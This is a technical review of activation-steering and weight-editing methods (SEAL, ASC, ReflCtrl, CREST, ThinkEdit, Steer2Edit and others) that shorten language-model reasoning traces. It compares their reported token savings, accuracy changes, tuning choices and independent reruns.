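They compared the method with SEAL and with Dynasor, an early-exit method that prompts the model for a trial answer every 32 tokens and stops once certainty reaches a threshold. The table shows the tokens saved and the change in accuracy, in points, for four distilled models on MATH-500.

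| Model | Dynasor | SEAL | Manifold Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 22%, +0.8 | 22%, +1.4 | 27%, +2.2 |
| Qwen-7B | 29%, 0.0 | 31%, −0.4 | 41%, +0.2 |
| Llama-8B | 21%, +0.2 | 23%, −0.4 | 28%, +0.2 |
| Qwen-14B | 8%, −0.2 | 10%, 0.0 | 41%, 0.0 |

The paper's headline 71% reduction in tokens comes from GSM8K, where the 1.5B model went from 2,035 tokens to 593 and its score rose by half a point. On programming and graduate-level science questions, the reductions were 12% to 27%.

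Uneven tuning weakens the comparison. Huang, Chen and colleagues chose the layer and strength for their own method on MATH-500, which is also one of the tests, but ran SEAL and Dynasor at their official settings. The choice of layer can greatly affect accuracy, which on the 7B model was 88.4% with a direction from layer 27 and 72.2% with one from layer 25. SEAL's official setting was layer 20, which is 70% of the way up the 7B model but less than halfway up the 48-layer 14B model. SEAL's developers had not tested the 14B model, and SEAL's poor saving on it may be due more to the wrong layer than to a worse method.

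Dynasor was also at a disadvantage because Huang, Chen and colleagues required it to write out a full solution after stopping, which adds tokens. They required this because they considered a bare answer impractical.

The AIME 2024 results are weak evidence. Manifold Steering appears to raise Llama-8B's score from 33.3% to 50.0%, a gain of five questions out of 30. Every score corresponds to a whole number of correct answers, which is consistent with each model answering each question only once. The unmodified model averaged 11,278 tokens under a limit of 16,384, so part of the gain may come from traces that now finish within the limit.

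### A limit on strength

Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram wanted to calculate the steering strength, γ, instead of searching for it (*Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, 2025). Their method, ASC, builds its vector from 50 questions. For each question, the target model writes its usual verbose trace, and GPT-4o writes a terse one that consists mostly of formulas. The target model then reads both traces, and its state at the last token of the verbose trace is subtracted from its state at the last token of the terse one. The vector is the average of these differences. During generation, ASC adds γ times the vector at every token, at a single layer.

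The formula for γ starts from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far steering shifts the probabilities of the next token. Azizi and colleagues keep it below 0.001. Let a be the distance that the logits move for each unit of γ. For small shifts the divergence is at most γ²a²/4, so the largest permitted strength is

γ = 2√0.001 / a

For example, if a is 0.2, γ is 0.32. A correction lowers γ when the logits do not respond linearly. For the distilled 7B model, the method gave a γ of 0.275, close to where accuracy began to fall in a sweep on MATH-500.

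That agreement is encouraging, but the limit is looser than it looks. Azizi and colleagues estimate *a* as the median over 50 states, so about half of those states move more than the formula assumes. The limit also applies to only one token at a time, and small shifts can add up over a trace of a thousand tokens, and it doesn't account for whether answers are correct.

ASC was tested against more black-box methods than the other three were. The comparison included Chain of Draft (the prompt that asks for five words per step), DEER, and a token limit in the prompt. The table again shows tokens saved and the change in accuracy.

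| Model and test | Chain of Draft | DEER | ASC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 54%, −0.6 | 46%, +1.0 | 61%, +0.2 |
| Distilled Qwen-7B, GSM8K | 49%, −0.7 | 15%, +2.0 | 50%, 0.0 |
| Distilled Llama-8B, MATH-500 | 15%, −0.4 | 20%, 0.0 | 34%, 0.0 |
| Distilled Llama-8B, GSM8K | 65%, 0.0 | 19%, +0.2 | 67%, +0.2 |
| QwQ-32B, MATH-500 | 25%, 0.0 | 26%, +0.8 | 51%, +0.4 |
| QwQ-32B, GSM8K | 27%, −0.3 | 36%, −0.2 | 46%, −0.1 |

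ASC saves the most tokens in every row of the table. The abstract's figure of up to 67.43% comes from Llama-8B on GSM8K, where prompting alone saved 65% with almost the same accuracy. The result for QwQ-32B on MATH-500 is better evidence for steering, because ASC saved about twice as many tokens there as either of the other methods.

The paper also lists results for SEAL, but those for the 7B model are identical to the ones SEAL's developers obtained with greedy decoding. Azizi and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and penalized repeated tokens, and their unmodified model used 3,984 tokens on MATH-500, compared with 3,389 in SEAL's tests. SEAL saved 21% against its own baseline and would appear to save 33% against ASC's, but neither figure measures how it would perform under ASC's settings.

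Azizi and colleagues drew their 50 calibration questions from the target datasets, including MATH-500, which is itself a test set, so a vector may have been tested on questions used to compute it. This overlap explains little of the saving, because a vector computed from GSM8K brought the 7B model to 1,631 tokens on MATH-500 with 88.8% accuracy, against 1,543 tokens and 89.0% for the vector computed from MATH-500. GPT-4o wrote the terse traces because a prompt told it to avoid prose, but the table lacks a simple control in which the target model receives the same prompt.

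### Steering only where a step begins

ASC changes the activations at every token. Yan and colleagues argue that this is risky, because each altered state feeds into later ones and the distortion builds up. ReflCtrl therefore acts only on the first token after a blank line. They estimate that a 2,000-token trace may contain only 10 to 20 such tokens.

To find the direction, ReflCtrl labels a step as reflective if it contains "wait", "let me check", "double-check" or "alternatively". It then takes the difference of means between reflective and other steps at the first token of each step, separately for the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer. The strength λ multiplies this difference, so negative values suppress reflection. ReflCtrl applies the direction in all layers except the first six and the last six.

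On Llama-8B with GSM8K, steering at every token damaged accuracy once λ fell below −0.2, while steering at step boundaries kept accuracy near the baseline down to about −1. Yan and colleagues averaged ten runs for each setting, more than the other developers reported. At λ = −0.96 they found these savings and accuracy changes:

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled Llama-8B | 48.5%, −1.8 | 31.6%, −3.8 |
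| Distilled Qwen-14B | 43.2%, −0.1 | 32.2%, −2.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 32.4%, −0.1 | 20.9%, −0.3 |

The abstract's claim of up to 43.2% fewer tokens at preserved accuracy comes from Qwen-14B on GSM8K's grade-school problems. The same model at the same strength lost 2.2 points of accuracy on the harder test. QwQ-32B lost almost nothing on either test, and Yan and colleagues conclude that stronger models do more redundant reflection. The loss on GSM8K does shrink with size among the distilled Qwen models, from 1.6 points at 1.5B to 0.9 at 7B and 0.1 at 14B.

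To check whether the savings came from giving up on hard questions, they also divided MATH-500 by how often the unmodified Llama-8B answered each question correctly. Steering saved 33% of the tokens on easy questions and 20% on hard ones, and accuracy on hard questions stayed at about 12%. Accuracy dropped from 98.0% to 94.8% on the 399 easy questions (roughly 13 lost answers) and from 60.0% to 53.2% on the 41 medium ones (roughly 3). Part of the drop on easy questions may be a statistical artifact, because a question that counts as easy after ten lucky runs will look worse in the next ten. Still, some of the reflection that steering removed from easy questions probably helped the model answer correctly.

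A fixed vector steers with the same strength on every question, which later papers criticize. *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026) argues that steering away from overthinking without a target leads to over-correction, and the model thinks too little. *Steering Large Reasoning Models Towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* replaces the single vector with a learned transformation that depends on the input.

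In plots for Llama-8B and Qwen-14B, ReflCtrl loses less accuracy than NoWait, its black-box baseline, at similar token counts. Both models are distilled, and NoWait's developers had already seen large losses on distilled models. The plots leave out QwQ-32B, on which NoWait had worked well. Yan and colleagues also cite ReflCtrl's adjustable strength, λ, as an advantage over NoWait, which is either on or off. But a logit penalty can be adjusted too, and SEAL's developers tried one at four strengths.

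### Running the vector in reverse

These experiments give good evidence that the vectors change the length of a trace, whatever the weaknesses of the methods they were compared with. They add only the vector and keep the model and questions the same. Reversing the vector's sign also reverses the effect. At λ = +0.48, ReflCtrl nearly tripled the length of Qwen-14B's traces on GSM8K, from 1,316 tokens to 3,746, and accuracy fell slightly. Reverse steering with the manifold direction produced hesitant text full of repeated checks. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2025), a vector derived from a single question with one long and one short solution could lengthen or shorten reasoning.

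In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning behaviors instead of length. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 500 tasks in ten categories, from logic puzzles to scientific reasoning, and had GPT-4o label each part of the distilled models' traces. The labels included backtracking and uncertainty (the model stating how sure it is). To compute the vector for each behavior, they averaged the activations over passages that show it, including the token just before each passage, and subtracted the average over the whole dataset.

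The researchers chose a layer by estimating how much adding each vector would change the model's next-token probabilities. Rerunning the model for every layer and passage would be slow, so they used attribution patching, which approximates the effect from one pass by multiplying the vector by the gradient of the output change. The estimated effects peaked in the middle layers. The researchers avoided early layers where the vectors resembled the embeddings of particular words.

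On 50 new tasks, adding the backtracking vector increased the share of backtracking, and subtracting it reduced that share. The uncertainty vector had the same effect on expressions of uncertainty. The two vectors are moderately similar, which is plausible because models often express doubt before they backtrack. Venhoff and colleagues stopped every response at 1,000 tokens and did not measure accuracy or tokens saved, so their results show control over behavior but not whether steering makes reasoning more efficient.

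The shortening may not come only from removing reflection. Yan and colleagues counted reflection and other reasoning tokens separately on GSM8K. In the distilled 7B model, steering cut reflection from 492 tokens per problem to 120 and other reasoning from 997 to 660, so nearly half of the reduction came from steps without a reflection keyword. Some of those steps may be calculations triggered by a reflection, as SEAL reports that execution steps usually follow one. Others may be reflections that the keywords missed, since the keyword rule found only 59% of the steps that a Qwen3-32B judge labelled as beginning a reflection. A vector based on the judge's labels gave similar results, so the crude keyword labels do not seem to have hurt the method much.

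### Rivals and tuning

| Method | Rivals the developers tested | Rivals they left out |
|---|---|---|
| SEAL | Logit penalty | Concise prompts, early exit, training |
| Manifold Steering | Dynasor, SEAL | Concise prompts, word bans, training |
| ASC | Chain of Draft, a token limit in the prompt, DEER; SEAL's published numbers | Word bans, training |
| ReflCtrl | Steering at every token, NoWait | Concise prompts, early exit, training |
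| Venhoff and colleagues | None | All |

Huang, Chen and colleagues left training methods out of their comparison because they considered them costly and aimed at a different part of the problem, so that a user could combine them with steering. This supports testing the combination, but someone who can afford only one still needs to know which works better.

Unequal tuning is harder to see in a table. A comparison with the unmodified model is enough to show that a vector shortens traces, but showing that it beats a prompt or a word ban requires an equal search for a good prompt or word list. None of these developers reports searching over prompts, although one of Vitenko's two concise prompts saved five times as much as the other. SEAL's comparison comes closest to an equal search, with four penalty strengths and three word lists. It is also the one in which steering and the black-box method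 performed almost equally on MATH-500, on the largest model with sampling.

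## Attention heads and direct weight edits

SEAL, ASC and the other methods in the last section change the residual stream itself or the combined output that a whole layer adds to it. But perhaps only a few parts of each layer, such as individual attention heads, produce the reflection. If so, researchers could find those parts and change only them. CREST, ThinkEdit and Steer2Edit all build on this idea, but their results conflict on which parts matter.

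### CREST: probing every head

In *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked for attention heads whose output differs between plain step-by-step work and reflection. They split reasoning traces into steps and labeled each step by keyword, much as SEAL's developers did, but grouped reflections and transitions as non-linear steps and called the rest linear. Then they ran the traces through the model again and recorded every head's output at the blank line that ends each step.

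Zhang and colleagues trained one probe per head on these recordings. Each probe is a small classifier that predicts from its head's output, a, whether the step was non-linear. It computes σ(θ·a), where θ is a list of learned weights and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the best heads' probes were right more than 85% of the time, while probes trained at randomly chosen tokens stayed near chance. The researchers call the heads with accurate probes cognitive heads. Most are in the deeper layers.

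An accurate probe shows that a head's output carries the information, but not that the head causes the next reflection. The closing blank line comes after the word "Wait", so a head that merely looks back to the start of the paragraph could score well. To test for a causal effect, Zhang and colleagues averaged each head's output over all non-linear steps to get a vector v, then subtracted a multiple of v from the 7% of heads with the most accurate probes after every step. On 100 MATH-500 problems, the number of reasoning steps changed with the size of the multiple. Doing the same to the 7% of heads with the least accurate probes changed little, which is good evidence that the choice of heads matters. In one example, subtracting v cut a trace from 17 steps to 12 and adding it lengthened the trace to 45, with the right answer each time.

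The full method, CREST, first cleans v much as Manifold Steering does, by keeping only the part that lies along the main directions in which the layer's head outputs vary. During generation, it removes each chosen head's component along v at every step's end and rescales what is left to the original length:

x′ = (‖x‖ / ‖y‖) y, where y = x − (v·x)v

With the earlier toy numbers, x = (2, 3) and v = (−0.6, 0.8), y is (2.72, 2.04) and has length 3.40. Rescaling y to the original length of 3.61 gives x′ = (2.88, 2.16). This rule has no steering strength to tune. But v is an average over non-linear steps rather than a difference of means, so it also contains whatever all paragraph breaks have in common, unless the cleaning happens to remove it.

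The last setting is the share of heads to steer, which the paper gives as 7% for the early experiment, 10% in the description of the method, and 38% as the best value and the default. Zhang and colleagues chose 38% from results on AIME 2022–24 with the distilled 1.5B and 7B models, then reported those models' scores on the same test. At 38%, CREST steers more than a third of the model's heads, although the search was for a few special ones.

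They compared CREST with SEAL, the early-exit method Dynasor, and a penalty on words such as "Wait". The table shows the tokens saved and the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the two larger mathematics tests, which have 500 and 90 problems.

| Model and test | Word penalty | SEAL | Dynasor | CREST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled 1.5B, MATH-500 | 20%, −0.6 | 25%, −2.4 | 41%, +5.0 | 25%, +0.8 |
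| Distilled 1.5B, AIME 2022–24 | 17%, +6.6 | 17%, +4.4 | 10%, +6.3 | 21%, +2.2 |
| Distilled 7B, MATH-500 | 21%, +0.8 | 17%, −0.4 | 10%, +0.4 | 34%, +0.8 |
| Distilled 7B, AIME 2022–24 | 19%, 0.0 | 9%, −2.2 | 25%, +0.7 | 31%, 0.0 |

The evidence for CREST is stronger on the 7B model, where it saved 31% to 34% of tokens on all four mathematics tests (the two above, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023) with no loss of accuracy. No rival saved more than 25% on any of them. On the 1.5B model, Dynasor used fewer tokens than CREST on MATH-500 and was more accurate. A fourth rival, Soft-Thinking, which lets the model reason with blends of tokens, lowered accuracy in all but one test. The baselines did not include a concise prompt or a trained model.

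The abstract's largest figures, 17.5 points of accuracy gained and 37.6% of tokens saved, both come from the 1.5B model on AMC 2023. The accuracy gain is seven more correct answers out of 40. Chance can change such numbers considerably, as the paper's two sets of results for the 1.5B model on AIME 2025 show. Accuracy rises from 20.0% to 30.0% in one table and from 17.0% to 20.3% in the other. The MATH-500 results have a different weakness. Zhang and colleagues describe their calibration data as 500 training examples from MATH-500, which is the size of the whole test set, so they may have computed the vectors from the test questions.

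CREST shortened reasoning less on larger models, by 12% to 20% on the distilled 32B model and by 0% to 9% on Qwen3-30B. Zhang and colleagues did not test competing methods on either model. The 32B model also gained 8.6 points on GPQA Diamond, but its unmodified score was 32.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. A baseline that low for a model of this size may mean that the evaluation misread some of its answers, in which case the gain would not show that the model got better at science.

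### ThinkEdit: an edit against short traces

Sun and colleagues designed ThinkEdit to lengthen reasoning traces. They had noticed that distilled DeepSeek models sometimes reasoned very briefly, and that accuracy on the hardest MATH problems was about 20 points lower when the traces were this short. They set out to find the attention heads responsible for the short traces and weaken them.

Sun and colleagues averaged what each head adds to the residual stream over all the tokens of traces shorter than 100 tokens, then scored the head by how far this average extends along the direction from long traces to short ones. If this direction is (0.6, 0.8) and a head contributes (10, 0) on average, its score is 10 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 6. They then used the projection described in the first section to edit the output matrices of the highest-scoring heads, which cluster in the middle layers.

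In the published version, Sun and colleagues edited about 4% of the heads, or 0.2% of the model's parameters. Accuracy rose by 6.39 points on the shortest responses and by 3.34 points overall. In an earlier version, they edited about 2% of the heads, and the gains were 5.44 and 2.43 points.

The overall gain looks less general in the earlier version's detailed results. It is an average over three models and five tests, and nearly half of it comes from the 1.5B model on elementary mathematics questions from MMLU, where accuracy rose from 68.5% to 86.2%. Sun and colleagues read the responses and found that the unedited model sometimes ignored the multiple-choice format. The three models gained between 2.7 and 6.7 points on GSM8K, but at most 0.5 points on MATH-500, which is within the variation between runs. On GSM8K, the shortest 5% of the unedited models' responses were more accurate than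 their responses on average, so a short trace is not always a bad sign.

The edit offers little guidance on how to shorten traces. It made the shortest traces longer, from 73 to 93 tokens for the shortest 5% of Llama-8B's responses on GSM8K. But average length over all responses rose by only about 3.5% on the 8B and 14B models and fell by 6.7% on the 1.5B model. These heads affect the length of the shortest traces but do not control length in general. Sun and colleagues did not try the reverse edit, which would strengthen the short component or remove a long one.

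Sun and colleagues steered the whole residual stream toward short traces before making any edit, and accuracy fell on all three models, on both GSM8K and the hardest MATH problems. SEAL and ASC shortened traces on similar models without such losses. The difference probably comes from the examples used to build each steering direction. Sun and colleagues' direction points toward traces of under 100 tokens, in which the model may have skipped necessary work, while SEAL's points from reflection toward ordinary calculation. Both kinds of steering can cut tokens but have opposite effects on accuracy.

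### Steer2Edit: from a steering vector to an edit

ThinkEdit removes a component from the heads above a cutoff and leaves the others unchanged. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, replaces this with a graded rule for the whole network. It uses the steering vector only to work out how much to change each part of the model, then writes the changes into the weights.

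The parts are the heads and the neurons of the feed-forward networks. A neuron produces one number, its activation, and adds that multiple of a fixed vector to the stream. Both kinds of part can be written as a matrix W that turns an input h into an output Wh. The edit is

W′ = W + λukᵀ

where ukᵀ is the matrix with the entry uᵢkⱼ in row i and column j. It is called a rank-one matrix because everything it writes lies along the single direction u. The edited output is Wh + λ(k·h)u. So u sets the direction of the change, k determines which inputs bring it about, and λ sets its size.

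Sun and colleagues require the edit to change the output only along the steering vector v. For any direction z perpendicular to v, the change along z is λ(k·h)(z·u), which must therefore be zero for every input. This requires z·u = 0 for every such z, so u must be parallel to v. They scale u to length one.

**Why k is parallel to Wᵀv.** Before the edit, the part already writes an amount s(h) = vᵀWh = (Wᵀv)·h along v, which is large for some inputs and zero for others. Sun and colleagues want the edit to act on the inputs where the part is already active along v, so they choose the k that maximizes the absolute correlation between the change and s(h). The change is proportional to k·h, so if k is parallel to Wᵀv, the change is an exact multiple of s(h) and the absolute correlation reaches its maximum of 1. They also scale k to length one.

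**Why λ is sparse.** Each part gets an importance score g, the cosine of the angle between v and Wμ, where μ is the part's average input. A score near 1 means that the part usually writes along v, a score near −1 that it writes against v, and a score near 0 that it has little to do with v. The λ values maximize

Σ gᵢλᵢ − ρ (α Σ |λᵢ| + ((1 − α)/2) Σ λᵢ²)

The first sum rewards large edits to parts with large scores. The absolute values penalize every edit, however small, which drives the weak ones to exactly zero, and the squares keep the rest from growing without limit. A higher ρ makes all edits smaller, and α (no longer a steering strength) sets how sparse they are. The solution for each part is

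λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

Here is an example with two numbers everywhere. Let v = (0.6, 0.8) point toward short traces, and let a head have the output matrix

| W | column 1 | column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| row 1 | 4 | 1 |
| row 2 | 2 | 3 |

1. The output direction u is v itself, since v already has length one.
2. Wᵀv = (4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8, 1 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8) = (4, 3). Its length is 5, so k = (0.8, 0.6).
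3. Suppose the average input is μ = (3, −2). Then Wμ = (10, 0), and the cosine with v is g = 0.6.
4. With ρ = 0.4 and α = 0.5, the threshold ρα is 0.2 and λ = (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.2 = 2.
5. The edit λukᵀ has the rows (0.96, 0.72) and (1.28, 0.96), so W′ has the rows (4.96, 1.72) and (3.28, 3.96).

For the average input (3, −2), the output changes from (10, 0) to (11.44, 1.92), and its component along v rises 40%, from 6 to 8.4. For the input (3, −4), the head outputs (8, −6), which has no component along v, so the edit changes nothing. Ordinary steering would have added the same vector in both cases. A head with g = 0.15 would fall below the threshold and stay unchanged. A head with g = −0.6 would get λ = −2, which weakens its output along v.

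Setting λ = −5 would remove everything the head in the example writes along v, whatever the input, which is exactly what ThinkEdit's projection does.

The second step does much less for neurons. A neuron has only one input number, so k can only be +1 or −1, and the edit adds a multiple of v to the neuron's output vector. Which inputs the edit affects then depends entirely on when the neuron is active. This matters because neurons accounted for most of the effect on reasoning length.

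### What the edit achieved

To study reasoning length, Sun and colleagues took the shortest and longest 5% of a model's traces on the GSM8K training set and computed the difference in mean activations between the two groups, separately for the attention and feed-forward parts of every layer. They tested two models, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 and OpenMath-Nemotron-7B, on GSM8K, MATH-500, GPQA and CodeMMLU, which consists of multiple-choice questions about programming.

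At matched accuracy, the edited models' traces were on average 12.2% shorter than the same models' traces under the strongest steering baseline, which shifts the attention and feed-forward outputs of every layer. Two other steering baselines, CAA and ODESteer, act at a single layer and hardly shortened the traces.

Comparing the methods at equal accuracy avoids having to weigh tokens against errors. But "matched" means matching the accuracy of the steered model, not the unmodified one, so both methods can lose accuracy together. On Qwen3, the edit seems to have lowered accuracy considerably. One of Sun and colleagues' ablations replaces k with the input direction that W amplifies most. This variant averaged 6,389 tokens on MATH-500, against 6,675 for the unmodified model, so it can stand in for a model that still reasons at nearly full length.

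| Test (Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507) | Variant that barely shortens | Steer2Edit |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.9%, 6,389 tokens | 92.2%, 4,136 tokens |
| GPQA | 67.5%, 8,780 tokens | 44.4%, 5,299 tokens |
| CodeMMLU | 93.9%, 4,622 tokens | 87.6%, 3,433 tokens |
| GSM8K | 93.6%, 1,613 tokens | 91.5%, 1,000 tokens |

Accuracy on graduate-level science fell by 23 points, which is hard to describe as preserved. The fall may partly reflect how Sun and colleagues chose the settings, since they ranked the candidates on validation data by length, the behavior they wanted to change. Nemotron lost much less accuracy. Compared with the same variant, its average accuracy fell from 73.0% to 72.1%, and its average length fell 13%, from 5,131 tokens to 4,445.

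The comparison also somewhat favors Steer2Edit because it has more settings to tune. Steering varies only in strength, while Steer2Edit has three settings, and its search began with 125 combinations for each model before narrowing to a finer grid. Trying more combinations makes it more likely that some will land beyond the steering curve.

The results depend heavily on the edit's settings. When Sun and colleagues scored the parts of Qwen3 by their raw output along v instead of by the cosine, layers with large outputs dominated the edit, and the model wrote 21 tokens per answer and got almost none right. When they dropped the absolute-value penalty, so that no part was spared, traces grew to 22,476 tokens on average and accuracy fell to 17.6%.

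Once a good setting is found, the edited model has a practical advantage over steering because it runs on standard software at full speed, whereas CREST has to intervene on more than a third of the heads at the end of every step. But the main comparison is between Steer2Edit and other steering methods, and the additional comparisons for reasoning cover only ASC and fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues did not test a concise prompt, word ban or early exit, so their 12.2% is an advantage of one internal method over another.

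### A few heads or many neurons

Steer2Edit's edits for reasoning length went mostly to neurons, in large numbers and across many layers. On Qwen3, editing attention heads had so little effect in the first search that Sun and colleagues left them out. When they varied the two edit budgets separately, relaxing the neuron budget shortened traces smoothly, while relaxing the head budget brought only marginal savings. For refusing harmful requests and answering truthfully, most of the effect was in a small number of heads, so the method does not simply favor neurons.

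This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a few heads govern reflection. CREST and ThinkEdit found heads partly because they searched only heads. That search may have been too narrow, since in ThinkEdit's preliminary steering, a direction taken after the feed-forward networks changed trace length just as one taken after the attention parts did. CREST worked best when it steered 38% of the heads, which suggests the behavior is more distributed than localized.

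Both findings can still be true, because CREST targets reflection and acts only where a step ends, while Steer2Edit targets length and computes its vectors from an average over every token of a trace. Yan and colleagues estimate that step boundaries make up 1% or less of a trace's tokens, so a head that matters only there would barely affect that average and would get a low score. The two methods were also tested on different models. CREST shortened reasoning most clearly in distilled models and only slightly in Qwen3-30B, the closest relative of the model in Steer2Edit's test.

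If Steer2Edit's result holds for other models, it has a practical drawback. Finding a few heads was appealing because an edit could leave the rest of the model untouched. An edit spread over many neurons in many layers is more likely to alter neurons with other functions. The loss on GPQA is consistent with that concern but doesn't prove it. A direct test would apply both interventions to one model, at step boundaries and at all tokens, and measure the number of reflections as well as length. Neither group has done this.

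## Steering methods rerun by other groups

Other groups have since rerun SEAL, ASC, CREST and ReflCtrl, mostly as baselines for their own methods. *Steering Large Reasoning Models Towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* compares SEAL with FlowSteer, which replaces the steering vector with a learned transformation. In *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) compared SEAL with a cleaner version of the same vector. Sun and colleagues compared ASC with Steer2Edit, and *DoubtLess* also includes a rerun of ASC. Hu and colleagues reran CREST and ReflCtrl.

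The table compares each rerun with the result from the method's developers. If they didn't test the same model, the table uses their result on the model closest in size. It shows tokens saved and the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on MATH-500 unless another test is listed.

| Method | Developers' result | Rerun | Rerun by |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | Distilled 1.5B: 30%, +11.0 | Same model: 33%, +11.6 | FlowSteer's developers |
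| SEAL | Distilled 1.5B: 30%, +11.0 | Same model: 29% of words, +12.6 | Zhuang and colleagues |
| SEAL | Distilled 7B: 21%, +3.6 | Same model: 22%, +3.2 | FlowSteer's developers |
| SEAL | QwQ-32B: 13%, +1.4 | Same model: 13%, +2.0 | FlowSteer's developers |
| ReflCtrl | QwQ-32B: 21%, −0.3 | Same model: 19%, −1.4 | Hu and colleagues |
| ReflCtrl | QwQ-32B: 21%, −0.3 | Qwen3-30B: 14%, −1.0 | Hu and colleagues |
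| ReflCtrl | Distilled Llama-8B: 32%, −3.8 | Qwen3-8B: 2% longer, 0.0 | Hu and colleagues |
| CREST | Qwen3-30B: 0% to 9%, depending on the test | Same model: 8% longer, −0.3 | Hu and colleagues |
| ASC | QwQ-32B: 51%, +0.4 | Qwen3-32B, seven other tests: 5%, +0.2 | *DoubtLess* |
| ASC | Distilled Qwen-7B: 61%, +0.2 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking: 0.6% longer, accuracy about the same | Sun and colleagues |

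### SEAL on its original models

The SEAL reruns agree closely with the original. FlowSteer's developers steered the same layers at the same blank lines and decoded greedily, as SEAL's developers had in their main tests. They also tried several steering strengths for SEAL and reported the best one, which favors SEAL.

The Manifold Steering and CREST papers contain earlier reruns of SEAL. Five groups have now run SEAL on the distilled 1.5B model with MATH-500, and it shortened the output by 22% to 33%. On the 7B model, four groups found reductions of 17% to 31%. The accuracy results agree less well, with changes on the 1.5B model ranging from −2.4 to +12.6 points. Every gain above 10 points came from runs with greedy decoding.

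On AIME 2024, SEAL did not shorten the larger models' reasoning traces. The 7B model's traces went from 9,903 tokens to 9,934 and QwQ-32B's from 10,791 to 10,795. Each model also solved one problem fewer, but a difference that small is not meaningful in a single run on 30 problems. Over all five tests, SEAL cut the 7B model's tokens by 14% and its time per answer by 12%, so the extra code hardly slowed generation.

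A tight token limit probably accounts for much of the accuracy gain in Zhuang and colleagues' tests. They cut responses off at 4,096 tokens, while the same model had averaged 4,526 tokens per question in the SEAL developers' tests with greedy decoding. SEAL raised accuracy by 12.6 percentage points with the 4,096-token limit and by 24.4 points with a 1,024-token limit, where the unmodified model scored only 18.2%.

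Their more useful finding is that most of the examples behind SEAL's vector seem to contribute noise. They took 541 places where SEAL's keyword rules had found a reflection or transition and had the model generate ten new continuations from just before each one. In 54% of cases, none of the ten continuations contained a reflection or transition. Only 36 places produced one at least eight times out of ten. A vector built from those 36 scored 49.6% under the 1,024-token limit, compared with 42.6% for the SEAL vector and an average of 42.5% for vectors built from equally small random samples. SEAL's developers had found that a shorter keyword list worked just as well, but that test could not have revealed this problem, because even a correctly labeled "Wait" may have occurred by chance.

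### ASC on Qwen3 models

ASC lost nearly all its effect on newer models. Sun and colleagues took the longest 5% of correct GSM8K responses, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite them concisely, and computed the steering vector for Qwen3-4B-Thinking from the pairs. They applied it three quarters of the way up the network, at the strength given by ASC's formula. Traces averaged 6,715 tokens with steering and 6,675 without it on MATH-500, and 4,349 with steering and 4,324 without it on CodeMMLU.

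Sun and colleagues conclude that the formula is too conservative. It limits how far steering can shift the next-token probabilities, and a shift large enough to shorten the distilled models' traces may be too small for Qwen3. But they report no results at other strengths, so it is unclear whether the steering was too weak or the vector pointed in the wrong direction.

*DoubtLess* reran ASC on Qwen3-32B with a strength chosen by a search on AIME 2026 problems, and ASC still saved only 5% of thinking tokens across seven tests. This makes the formula a less likely cause of the small savings. ASC saved the most on AIME 2024, at 12%, and saved 4% on programming and graduate-level science.

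The vector may be part of the explanation. In the original experiments, GPT-4o wrote terse traces that consisted mostly of formulas. For the *DoubtLess* rerun, Qwen3-32B wrote both sets of traces, one with its normal instruction and one with an added request to be brief. Those two sets presumably differ less than the original ones, so their average difference may contain less information about how to compress a trace. The rerun also used the training-free version in ASC's released code and applied it at layer 57 of 64, the layer ASC's developers chose for QwQ-32B.

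### How Reflection Steering works

Hu and colleagues ran CREST and ReflCtrl to compare them with their own four-stage method, Reflection Steering. They developed it because steering along an ordinary difference of means may also suppress useful reasoning.

1. **Find a direction.** At each layer, it takes the difference of means between reflective and non-reflective positions. It uses every token of a reflective step, where ReflCtrl uses only the first.
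2. **Clean the direction.** Principal component analysis, as in Manifold Steering, keeps only the part of the direction that lies along the main axes of variation. The method then averages all the activations, reflective or not, and scales the result to a unit vector μ, which stands for reasoning in general. It removes the part of the direction that lies along μ.
3. **Choose the layers.** It steers one layer at a time on 20 calibration questions, at several strengths. It keeps a layer only if the number of reflection markers falls at every strength, falls further as the strength rises, and the model never collapses into repetition.
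4. **Remove part of the component.** At every token, in the chosen layers, it computes h′ = h − (1 − α)(d·h)d, where d is the cleaned direction. Hu and colleagues settled on α = 0.7, which removes 30% of the component.

In a two-dimensional example, the first cleaning leaves the direction (4, −1), and μ is (0.6, 0.8). The direction's component along μ is 4 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1.6. Subtracting 1.6μ leaves (3.04, −2.28), and scaling this to length one gives d = (0.8, −0.6). A state h = (10, 5) has a component of 5 along d. Removing 30% of that component means subtracting 1.5d, which gives (8.8, 5.9).

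The third stage exists because small edits grow as they pass through later layers. Hu and colleagues changed one layer of Qwen3-30B at a time and measured the effect on the final layer. For 43 of 44 layers, the change was larger at the final layer than at the edited one, and changes to earlier layers generally grew more. Calibration kept 14 of the 44 layers in this model but only 2 of 34 in Qwen3-8B.

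Their ablations on GPQA Diamond support most of these steps. The full method saved 20.9% of tokens with no loss of accuracy. When they didn't remove μ, it saved 43.4% but accuracy fell by 3.5 points, which fits their suspicion that the raw direction also suppresses useful reasoning. Steering every candidate layer instead of only the calibrated ones saved hardly any more tokens, and accuracy fell by 4 points.

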